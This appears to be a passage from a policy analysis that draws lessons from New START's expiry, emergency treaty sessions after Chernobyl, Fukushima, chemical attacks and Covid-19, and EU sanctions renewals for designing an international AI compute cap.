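New START then weakened well before its final date. The two countries had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused when the United States tried to restart them in 2022. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its participation. Putin said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped sharing data, and the United States withheld its own data in response.

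American officials later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had not gone far above it. They could not confirm this by inspection. The United States could not verify Russia's compliance with the limit, according to three consecutive annual reports cited in NTI's fact sheet *The End of New START*.

### How the last limits ended

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, but he did not propose any inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires." His administration never formally answered the offer, and the treaty ended on 5 February.

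Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, records what each government said the week New START expired. Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the next agreement should cover all Russia's nuclear weapons and address China's rapid build-up. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. China's disarmament ambassador said China would not join talks at that stage and urged Washington to accept Russia's offer. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits for six months. Russia's spokesman confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

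The three numerical limits ended that day, as did the legal right to inspections, which neither side had used for almost six years. The parties also lost their joint commission and their promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. CFR warns that if a missile-warning satellite now loses its view, analysts might suspect that an attack has begun. The two countries still notify each other of missile launches.

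Because New START had an end date, Trump could let its limits lapse without formally withdrawing. Japan and Russia had done the same with their limits under the Kyoto Protocol. A permanent treaty might not have lasted either. In 2019 the United States withdrew from its medium-range missile treaty with Russia, which had no end date, and Putin might have left a permanent New START in 2023 instead of suspending it.

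### Whether expiry cleared the way for something better

Critics of New START's lapse think it removed the last limit on the American and Russian arsenals without replacing it. FAS estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry, though it considers that highly unlikely. More realistically, the United States could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) argues that the existing American force is more than enough to deter an attack, and that Russia and China would respond to any increase.

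Defenders of the lapse reply that the treaty was out of date. Long calls today's security conditions "night and day" compared with those of 2010. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and conclude that treaties between Washington and Moscow alone are structurally inadequate. New START also left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. Long would add a modest number of American warheads to cover the new targets in China. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, objects that Russia and China would then add warheads too, leaving the United States with the same problem.

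The defenders are right about what the treaty omitted, but the evidence so far is against their claim that its expiry would open the way to a better one. In August 2026, six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *How America's "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, cited a source who said Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Albertson observes that the American demands closely resemble those of the two previous administrations, with little indication of what the United States would give in return.

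When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not mention negotiations on limits (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. He did think the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, *Ryabkov*, 2026). The most hopeful sign was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

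Ten months after New START expired, nobody is negotiating a replacement, and the arms race that critics fear has not clearly begun. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already below it, and satellites can count launchers, so the pledge would need no cuts or inspections. It would not limit warheads, which satellites can't count, and Lewis presents it mainly as a way to gain time for talks.

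### When a deadline helps

A government that refuses new terms as a treaty expires may end up with no treaty. If both governments think that would be much worse than the old terms, each will accept revisions it would otherwise have rejected, so the deadline helps them reach a new deal. If one government expects to do better without a treaty than under any terms its rival would offer, it can let the treaty expire.

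The arms treaties fit this pattern. In 2010 American commanders feared losing sight of Russia's forces, and Russia wanted a treaty too. In 1934 Japan expected to gain from building warships freely. In 2026 Trump thought he could get a better agreement later and saw little harm in the lapse. Inferring what a government expected only from what it then did would be circular, but Chilton's testimony and Trump's interview both came before the outcomes they help explain. Five deadlines are a small sample, and relations between the United States and Russia were much worse in 2026 than in 2010.

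The threat of a lapse also puts pressure only on governments that the treaty constrains. New START did not limit China's forces, so China had no limits to lose when it ended. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has 600 or more warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. That gap gives China little reason to accept limits now. Albertson argues that China will negotiate only when it judges that staying out is worse than the deal on offer, and that changing its judgment will probably take years of American military responses combined with inducements.

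Often both governments would lose from a lapse, but one would lose more. The one that would lose less can then demand concessions, as Kyl's senators did on a smaller scale, so a deadline can bring a new deal that is worse for the more worried party than the old one. In a treaty between two rival powers, either can cause a lapse by holding out. The NPT avoided a lapse in 1995 partly because a majority of its parties could extend it, so no single state could end the treaty that way.

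### A compute cap between a leader and a pursuer

Suppose the United States and China agree to a five-year cap on the compute used in any training run, as in the first phase of Finke's proposal. A single cap most restricts the country with more chips, so the United States, which has the lead, would gain the most freedom when the cap ended. China might value the cap as Katō valued naval limits, because it restrains a rival that could otherwise build faster.

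A rough calculation shows which beliefs matter. Give a renewed cap a value of zero. If the cap lapses, the two countries race, and each government estimates its own chance of coming first, w, and the added chance that the race ends in catastrophe, c. Suppose coming first is worth 1 point, coming second costs 1 point and a catastrophe costs H points. The value of a lapse is then

w − (1 − w) − cH = 2w − 1 − cH

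A government prefers the lapse when this is above zero, which means when c is less than (2w − 1)/H.

| Government's estimate of its chance of coming first | Prefers a lapse if it puts the risk of catastrophe below (H = 10) | Prefers a lapse if it puts the risk of catastrophe below (H = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% or less | Never | Never |

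Suppose a leader gives itself a 70% chance of winning the race, a pursuer gives itself 30%, and both think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, the leader prefers a lapse and the pursuer wants to renew, so the cap expires. At 5%, both prefer to renew. But a lapse would then leave the leader only 0.1 points worse off and the pursuer 0.9, so the leader could insist on a looser cap or more intrusive inspections in China in return for renewing.

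Both governments may also be too confident. If each gives itself a 60% chance, at least one of them is wrong, but both will let the cap lapse if they put the risk below 2%. But a serious accident shortly before the deadline could raise both governments' estimates of the risk and make renewal easy. The formula leaves out, among other things, the cost of the cap itself and the possibility that a third country overtakes both. If one did, both might want the cap to lapse, much as some American officials thought New START constrained the United States against China.

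The estimates can change during the term. Chinese leaders who expect to be behind when the cap ends would want to renew it. If they expected their chip industry to catch up by then, they might decide they were better off without the cap, as Japan did with the naval treaties in 1934. American leaders who saw their advantage shrinking could become keener on the cap. Negotiators who choose a five-year term are therefore guessing what both governments will believe when it ends, possibly under different leaders. Other disputes could also affect renewal. China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and a vote on renewing the cap might fall during a similar quarrel.

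If an AI cap lapsed, the damage would also come faster than it did after New START lapsed. According to FAS, the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months and refilling its empty missile silos several years. That gives diplomats some time to repair a nuclear lapse. Without an AI cap, a company could train and release several models in fourteen months, the length of the gap after START I.

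### Signs of which case holds

Governments seldom announce that they hope a treaty will lapse, but they sometimes fund preparations for it. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START, for work after 1 March 2026, a few weeks after the treaty was due to end. The funding could have been a precaution, so it did not by itself show that the United States wanted the limits to end. The equivalent for AI would be chips and data centres scheduled to be ready just after the cap ends. Companies also need chips to run existing models for customers, so a large chip order would prove little. Clusters with very fast connections between tens of thousands of chips would be better evidence, because developers need those mainly to train very large models.

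Offering a brief, unconditional extension of the limits is a more direct test of whether a government fears a lapse. A government that does should accept, since it loses nothing by keeping the old terms while talks continue. Biden and Putin accepted such an extension in 2021. Trump's silence on Putin's offer suggested that his administration did not much mind a lapse, though the lack of inspections was also a reasonable cause to hesitate. An offer to extend an AI cap should therefore include inspections, so that a government could not use their absence as an excuse to refuse.

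Conditions that the other side cannot meet are another warning sign. Albertson thinks making any arms control effort depend on China's participation would probably make it fail from the start. Similarly, a government that refused to renew an AI cap unless every country with a large data centre joined might sincerely want a wider agreement, or it might want the cap to end. Its response to a temporary extension would help show which.

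Inspectors could also supply evidence about w and c. Regular counts of each country's chips, and tests of how many months separate their best permitted models, would show both governments how a race was likely to go. Shared safety tests might bring their estimates of the risk closer together. If the counts showed a wide and growing American lead while American officials dismissed the risk, the other parties should expect a lapse and plan for it.

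The parties would need to find out early whether the others intend to renew the cap. New START took almost a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force, so an offer made 136 days before the deadline, like Putin's, would leave too little time for a replacement. If the parties had to state their intentions two years ahead, the notice period in the Washington Naval Treaty, a refusal would leave roughly enough time to negotiate and ratify a new cap before the old one ended.

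## Whether emergency sessions meet and decide in time

Two years' notice helps with a known expiry date, but a sudden advance in AI would call for an extraordinary session. Governments have called such sessions after a reactor explosion, a triple meltdown, a run of chemical attacks and a pandemic. Negotiators can see how long each stage took by counting the days from each event to the session, to a decision and to a binding rule.

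### Who can call a session

Each of the bodies involved has a rule for meeting outside its regular schedule.

| Body | Who can call an emergency session | Deadline for holding it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention | The conference itself, its Executive Council, or one party with the support of a third of the members | 30 days after the request |
| World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's members | Its Executive Board, or a majority of the members | 90 days after the request |
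| Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety | A majority voting at a meeting, or one party with the support of a majority | Six months, if a party asks |
| General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Its Board of Governors, or a majority of the members | None in its statute |

The chemical weapons rule is the easiest to use, since a third of the members can force a meeting within a month. But these deadlines start only when someone requests a meeting, and governments can take a long time to ask. After the first reports of Covid-19, the World Health Assembly took seventeen months to decide to hold a special session, then scheduled it for six months later.

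### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. No worldwide treaty obliged the Soviet government to warn anyone, and it admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

On 21 May 1986, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have experts draft two agreements, one on warning other countries and one on helping them. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries began work in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by consensus on 15 August. A special session of the General Conference adopted them on 26 September, 153 days after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987, according to the OECD Nuclear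 Energy Agency (2020).

Under the notification convention, a government must immediately report any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then details such as the amount of radioactive material released and the weather that might carry it. Each party also keeps a contact point open at all hours. The assistance convention lets an affected country ask for experts and equipment. Other parties must answer promptly, but they may refuse.

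Governments agreed to these duties quickly mainly because the duties required little of them. No government had to close or redesign a reactor. The list of covered facilities includes every nuclear reactor but not nuclear weapons, so the military powers did not have to report accidents with their warheads. Some governments wanted a wider duty. The session's final document, published by the IAEA (1986), only took note of their statements, so the conference did not have to reopen the text.

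Governments that wanted to keep building reactors also had a reason to act, because they needed to reassure their neighbours. One delegate told the session that Chernobyl had dealt nuclear energy a near-fatal blow, and that the industry's future and some developing countries' access to cheap power were at stake (IAEA record of the debate).

The experts could also draw on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The accident persuaded governments to make similar rules binding.

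The rules for joining removed the last source of delay. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and a state could consent by signing, without ratification. Three did so on the day it opened for signature, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and it took effect about thirty days later. Governments that needed their parliaments' approval could apply it provisionally or join later, and states could opt out of compulsory arbitration. The convention now has 136 parties.

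These measures did not make reactors safer. Governments negotiated a separate treaty for that, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and adopted it on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after the explosion. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the treaty needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with a working reactor. It took effect in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident, whereas the rule about warnings had taken 184 days.

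### Fukushima, 2011

The Convention on Nuclear Safety sets broad duties and few technical standards. Every three years, each party reports on its nuclear plants and takes questions from the others. This system faced its hardest test after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. More than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, and treaty talks followed (The Japan Times, 2015).

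The parties were already due to hold a regular review in Vienna the next month, and could have used it to start work on new rules. Instead they agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, for which each government would write a short report, according to the Council of the EU's *Report prepared for the Second Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Extraordinary Meeting* (2012). They had a good reason to wait, because engineers were still working out what had happened inside the reactors, but the meeting did not open until 535 days after the accident.

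More than 600 people from 64 of the 75 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety attended its extraordinary meeting in 2012 (IAEA, *States Conclude Discussions on Nuclear Safety*, 2012). The parties set up a working group to list possible improvements and, where necessary, propose amendments. Its report was due at the next regular review, in 2014.

Switzerland submitted its own amendment in December 2013. It would have required governments to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. The amendment's next sentence applied the same objectives to existing plants. This caused trouble because owners of old reactors might have had to pay for major alterations.

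At the 2014 review, two-thirds of the parties voting chose to send the Swiss proposal to a diplomatic conference. A preparatory group chaired by Argentina's ambassador, Rafael Grossi, then met eight times. By the time the conference opened on 9 February 2015, he had concluded that the proposal could not win consensus. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) shows that the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety in a single day. Under the declaration, new plants should meet much the same objectives as in the Swiss proposal, but owners of existing plants need only make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The parties agreed to cover these principles in their regular reports, though the principles are not legally binding.

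Diplomats told The Japan Times that the United States had derailed the amendment. Opponents argued that it would stall in national parliaments. Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, Hans Wanner, later accepted part of this argument, saying that too many countries could not have ratified it for domestic reasons (World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*).

If consensus proved impossible, the convention allowed two-thirds of all parties, or 52 of 77, to adopt an amendment by vote. But it would have taken effect only after three-quarters of all parties, or 58, had ratified it, and only for those that had. Grossi told delegates that a "two speed" regime would be a clear loss. Countries with the oldest reactors would have been the most likely not to ratify.

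Other responses to Fukushima came much sooner. Ministers met at the IAEA in June 2011, and its members endorsed a voluntary action plan that September. Grossi said nearly all the parties with nuclear plants had carried out or promised new safety assessments. Governments acted in the first year, mostly through their own regulators. An AI treaty could benefit from similar national responses, but only where regulators want to restrain their own countries' companies.

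### Chemical attacks, 2018

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. On 7 April, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to name the culprit. A joint team with the United Nations had named culprits in Syria until November 2017, when it closed because Russia had vetoed its renewal.

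Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. On 30 May, eleven states requested a special session, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). They needed support from a third of the 193 members, or 65 states. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that more than 64 had given it by early June, and that the organisation had held only three special sessions in the previous 21 years. This one opened in The Hague on 26 June, 27 days after the request.

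Britain submitted a revised draft four days before the session, with the support of 30 other countries (SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute on arms and conflict). Opponents tried to slow the session down by forcing a vote on the agenda, which Britain's side won by 98 to 9, and by proposing five amendments, none of which received more than 23 votes. Burundi offered a rival draft, with support from Iran, Belarus and others.

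On the second evening the conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with Russia, China and India against. The rule required two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, which came to 71, so the 26 abstentions counted by SIPRI did not raise the threshold. If the rule had required two-thirds of the 152 states taking part, the draft would have needed 102 votes and failed. The conference was able to decide quickly in large part because the convention leaves abstentions out of the count.

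The decision took effect immediately, and no parliament had to approve it, because it instructed an organisation that every member had already joined. Russia's delegation leader, Georgy Kalamanov, expressed "categorical disagreement" in a written statement and accused the sponsors of politicising and dividing the organisation (Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). But the OPCW did not need Russia's help to analyse samples, interview witnesses or publish names.

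The investigators took much longer to use the new power than states took to grant it. They published their first findings in April 2020, on attacks in Syria three years earlier. They did not blame the Syrian air force for the Douma attack until January 2023, nearly five years after it happened.

### Covid-19

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. The World Health Assembly held a special session, only its second since 1948, from 29 November to 1 December 2021, after COVID-19 had killed millions of people. The delegates had no draft treaty to consider, and their main decision was to set up a body to negotiate one by May 2024.

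The negotiators missed that date. The Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025 (WHO), after talks that ran "until the last hour", according to the Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026). The United States had announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO and took no further part in the talks.

Even then, governments had left one of the hardest questions, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), to a later annex. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and sixty must then ratify it before it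 takes effect.

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. They asked to extend the deadline to May 2027 or to hold an earlier special session during 2026 (WHO (2026)), but no special session has taken place. In September they were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. Ramakrishnan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that a few delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush" (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The latest round ended on 13 November with another promise to finish by May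 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

The same governments finished a less ambitious reform sooner. On 1 June 2024 they adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments did not need sixty ratifications. They took effect on 19 September 2025 for all members except those that had rejected them, such as the United States.

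### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

The days in this table run from the Chernobyl explosion, the Fukushima earthquake, the Salisbury poisoning and the first report from Wuhan.

| Rule | Emergency session opened | Governments agreed on a text | Binding rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl: duty to give early warning | Day 151 | Day 153 | Day 184 |
| Chernobyl: assistance after an accident | Day 151 | Day 153 | Day 306 |
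| Chernobyl: Convention on Nuclear Safety | None | Day 2,974 | Day 3,834 |
| Fukushima: Swiss amendment | Day 535 | Day 1,431, as a voluntary declaration | Never |
| Chemical attacks: power to name culprits | Day 114 | Day 115 | Day 115 |
| Covid-19: amended health regulations | None | Day 1,614 | Day 2,089 |
| Covid-19: pandemic agreement | Day 699 | Day 1,967, without its annex | Not by day 2,531 (5 December 2026) |

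The results depend on the starting dates. The chemical weapons decision took 81 days counted from the Douma attack, or 222 counted from the closure of the joint investigation team in November 2017. The November date is arguably fairer, because that was when the gap in the rules opened. The order would be much the same with either date.

If AI time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow about 1.8-fold in the 115 days that the OPCW's members needed, and about 2.6-fold before a rule like the early-warning convention took effect. An AI limit with a fourfold tolerance could still be adequate after either delay. But in the 1,431 days between the Fukushima earthquake and the Vienna Declaration, horizons would grow about 1,900-fold.

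There are too few cases for a simple count to show which feature of a process made it fast. Comparing pairs of decisions about the same event is more informative, because the shock and the governments were the same or nearly the same.

After the chemical attacks, the June session decided by vote. At the convention's regular five-yearly review in November 2018, members worked by consensus and failed to agree on a final document. They disagreed over Syria's use of chemical weapons and over who should assign blame for attacks (Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). The voting rule best explains the different outcomes. But consensus is not always slow, since the experts who wrote the Chernobyl conventions also worked by consensus and finished in less than four weeks.

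After Chernobyl, governments took longer to accept rules that placed a heavier burden on them. Those with reactors could almost immediately accept a duty to report accidents, but they took eight years to agree on even mild safety duties and another two to ratify them. The Swiss amendment ran into the same problem when it proposed stricter duties for existing plants.

Ratification explains part of the gap between the two Covid-19 reforms. Sixty states must ratify the pandemic agreement before it takes effect, whereas governments accepted the amended health regulations unless they objected. The agreement also demands more, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ratification. But even the opt-out rule left a long wait, since governments had about ten months to object and the amendments took effect a year after the WHO formally notified governments of them.

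A prepared text helps only if governments already want roughly what it contains. Britain brought a draft to The Hague, and governments adopted it in two days. Switzerland had a two-sentence draft more than a year before the Vienna conference, but the conference did not adopt it. The World Health Assembly had no draft at its special session and took three and a half years to produce one.

| Rule | How governments decided | Text ready before the session | Cost to powerful states | Ratification |
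|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of nuclear accidents | Consensus | Yes | Low | Optional |
| Power to name culprits | Two-thirds of votes cast | Yes | Political, mainly for Russia and its allies | No |
| Swiss amendment | Consensus | Yes | High for owners of old reactors | Yes |
| Amended health regulations | Consensus | Existing rules to build on | Moderate | No, but states could opt out |
| Pandemic agreement | Consensus | No | High for vaccine producers | Yes |

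The rules that took effect within a year either demanded little of powerful states or worked without their cooperation. A new compute limit would require the United States and China to stop their own companies from training models above it, so other countries could not impose one by outvoting them at an emergency session. Outvoting Russia worked in 2018 because the OPCW's investigators could do their job anyway, whereas inspectors could not count the chips in American or Chinese data centres without the host government's cooperation.

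An emergency session could make some useful decisions quickly. Governments could probably agree within six months to report incidents to one another. If the treaty already had a technical body, they could decide within about four months to have it investigate something new, such as a training method that evades the compute threshold, as long as the treaty let them decide by vote and the body had the access it needed. They could impose a new limit quickly only by using a power granted in advance, such as the power to order a temporary freeze, so that no parliament had to ratify it.

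Two governments can arrange a meeting much faster than 190 can, and rivals have sometimes agreed quickly. After the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to agree on a direct communications link, and the agreement took effect the day they signed it. But like the early-warning convention, the hotline cost almost nothing and restrained neither side, so it is weak evidence that two rivals could agree as quickly on a limit.

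### When nothing has gone wrong yet

All four emergencies began with deaths, injuries or mass evacuation. Harm does not guarantee a rule, as the slow results after Fukushima and Covid-19 show, but it does establish that there is a problem to discuss. When the only evidence is a test showing that an AI model could break into banks, officials can still doubt the test, the danger or the motives of whoever published it.

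Governments faced almost this situation in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but did not release it broadly because of the risk (RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026)). On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of big American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). Eight days later, G7 finance chiefs discussed the model. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that ministers discussed the need for an international framework to govern AI, since no country could handle such risks alone.

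A capability result can bring governments together within days. But this case is weaker evidence of that than the dates suggest, because the ministers were already in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and nobody had to call a special session. Nuclear regulators had likewise already been due to meet in Vienna a month after Fukushima. If Anthropic had announced the model in August, the first ministerial discussion might have come weeks later.

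China was also absent. The Financial Stability Board, which normally coordinates responses to threats to the financial system, includes China, but it has mostly avoided cyber risks because some members are reluctant to share information in such a broad group. The discussion therefore took place among allies, so it doesn't show whether a rival would attend an emergency session, which matters more for an AI treaty.

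The results have been modest, and none of them obliges a developer to do anything. In May the G7's finance ministers asked an expert group to share information and identify good practice (Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026)). In June the G7's leaders called for coordination between regulators, banks and technology companies (MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026)). In October, more than six months after Mythos appeared, Japan's finance minister said the G7 planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, but officials had set no date (EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026)).

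The Star reports that officials at first did not know enough to judge how large an advance Mythos was, and that the US Treasury's technology team was still trying to get access to it. Most of what they knew came from Anthropic, the company that built it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said on a podcast that Anthropic was good at "scaring people" when it launched products (bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026)). An actual bank theft would have been harder to dismiss. Governments also saw the model as useful, and the White House encouraged banks to use it to look for their own weaknesses. When a dangerous capability also helps defenders, ministers have a reason to widen access as well as to restrict it.

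Astronomers have a better system for acting on a measurement before harm occurs. Under an agreed rule, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the United Nations when an asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A telescope network first reported 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. On 29 January 2025, 33 days later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3%. The UN's space office then warned all member states for the first time under this rule, according to the Global Challenges Foundation.

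SMPAG, a group of space agencies, has its own threshold, which is an impact risk of more than 1% from an object more than 50 metres across. Its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the group considered the asteroid, decided it was too early for immediate action and kept watching. The estimated risk peaked at 3.1%. By 23 February it had fallen to 0.004%, and the network issued its final notification (IAWN, 2025) the next day.

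The alarm was harmless, and no government seems to have treated it as a scandal, partly because nobody owned the evidence. Three separate centres calculated the probability from observations made around the world, so no country could suspect a rival or a company of inventing it. Nobody lost anything by warning the UN, either. An AI test result usually belongs to a company that gains or loses from it, and an alarm might delay a product worth billions. The asteroid rule shows that governments can agree on a number in advance and let it trigger a warning. It has not yet shown that they would pay for a response, which here would have meant launching a spacecraft.

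Treaty negotiators could look for stronger evidence in the next few capability scares. The strongest would be an unscheduled meeting between American and Chinese officials, called because of a test result. An alert about a test result, sent through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create, would be weaker evidence. The alert would count for more if the officials had run the test themselves or could repeat it, because they would then be reacting to the capability rather than to a press release. If a government delayed one of its own companies' models at a rival's request, that would show that the meeting could affect governments' decisions.

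Governments can test their emergency procedures without waiting for another Mythos. The IAEA regularly runs exercises under the Chernobyl conventions, some of which only check whether contact points answer. An AI agreement could do the same with invented test results. For example, a technical body could tell both governments, without warning, that a fictional model had broken into 24 of 40 test networks, and ask each to send a delegation with authority to decide on a freeze. The body could then record how many days each government took to confirm the message, send its delegation and reach a decision. If one of them needed 40 days to give its delegates instructions, the parties would know that a 30-day freeze was too short, and could lengthen it before a real alarm.

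## Whether frequent renewal tires governments and strengthens holdouts

Exercises like these would add to the reviews, technical updates and renewals that an AI agreement already needs, and the speed of AI progress is a reason to hold all of them often. Frequent renewal risks causing renegotiation fatigue and giving holdouts more chances to bargain. When the same agreement comes back every few months, ministers stop attending and ministries give their experts other work. Eventually a renewal fails or passes unchecked because nobody prepared. A holdout, however, prepares thoroughly. It knows the date by which the others need its consent and can ask for something in return at each renewal.

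Fatigue and holdouts both lead to late and difficult renewals, but they need different remedies. Fewer meetings and simpler paperwork would help tired governments. A longer interval between renewals would also give a holdout fewer chances to use its leverage, but the holdout keeps that leverage for as long as the agreement can't continue without its consent.

### The odds of surviving repeated renewals

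Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of success. If the parties renew once in five years, the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving. If they renew every year, all five renewals have to succeed, and the chance falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten half-yearly renewals, it is 35%.

| Renewals in five years | Chance of surviving them all at 90% each | Chance each would need for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
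| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 (yearly) | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 (half-yearly) | 35% | 99.0% |
| 20 (quarterly) | 12% | 99.5% |

A 90% chance isn't especially pessimistic. If governments decide independently, two of them have about a 90% chance of both agreeing when each is 95% likely to agree. For the EU's 27 members to have the same chance of all agreeing, each would have to be 99.6% likely to agree.

But a half-yearly vote may be more likely to pass than a five-yearly one. A six-month renewal commits governments to less, and officials can reuse the previous text. A government that refuses to continue something everyone is used to also attracts more attention than one that objects to something new. If these advantages give each half-yearly vote a 99% chance of passing, ten in a row are about as likely to pass as one five-yearly vote with a 90% chance.

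The chances may not be independent either, and the effect depends on how long quarrels last. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a quarrel that makes renewal impossible. If every quarrel ends within the year, a yearly agreement survives five years only if none of them brings a quarrel, while a five-yearly agreement is threatened only by a quarrel in its final year. Their chances of survival are again 59% and 90%. If quarrels last for many years, any quarrel that begins during the term will continue until the five-yearly vote, so both agreements have a 59% chance. The longer term then only delays the lapse, although a delay of several years may be very valuable. Japan's turn against the naval treaties in the 1930s was a lasting change of this kind.

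### The EU's six-month sanctions

The EU's sanctions on Russia show how governments behave when a measure lapses unless all 27 members renew it. One main set, the economic sanctions, dates from 2014 and restricts trade, finance, energy and technology, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The other freezes the assets of named people and companies and bans the people from travelling to the EU. Until 2026 both sets came up for renewal every six months, on different dates, so a holdout had four deadlines a year to use as leverage.

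The EU has renewed the economic sanctions more than twenty times without a lapse. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, twenty in a row would succeed only about 12% of the time, so the real chance has probably been higher. It could still have been below 99%, since at 95% twenty in a row would succeed about 36% of the time.

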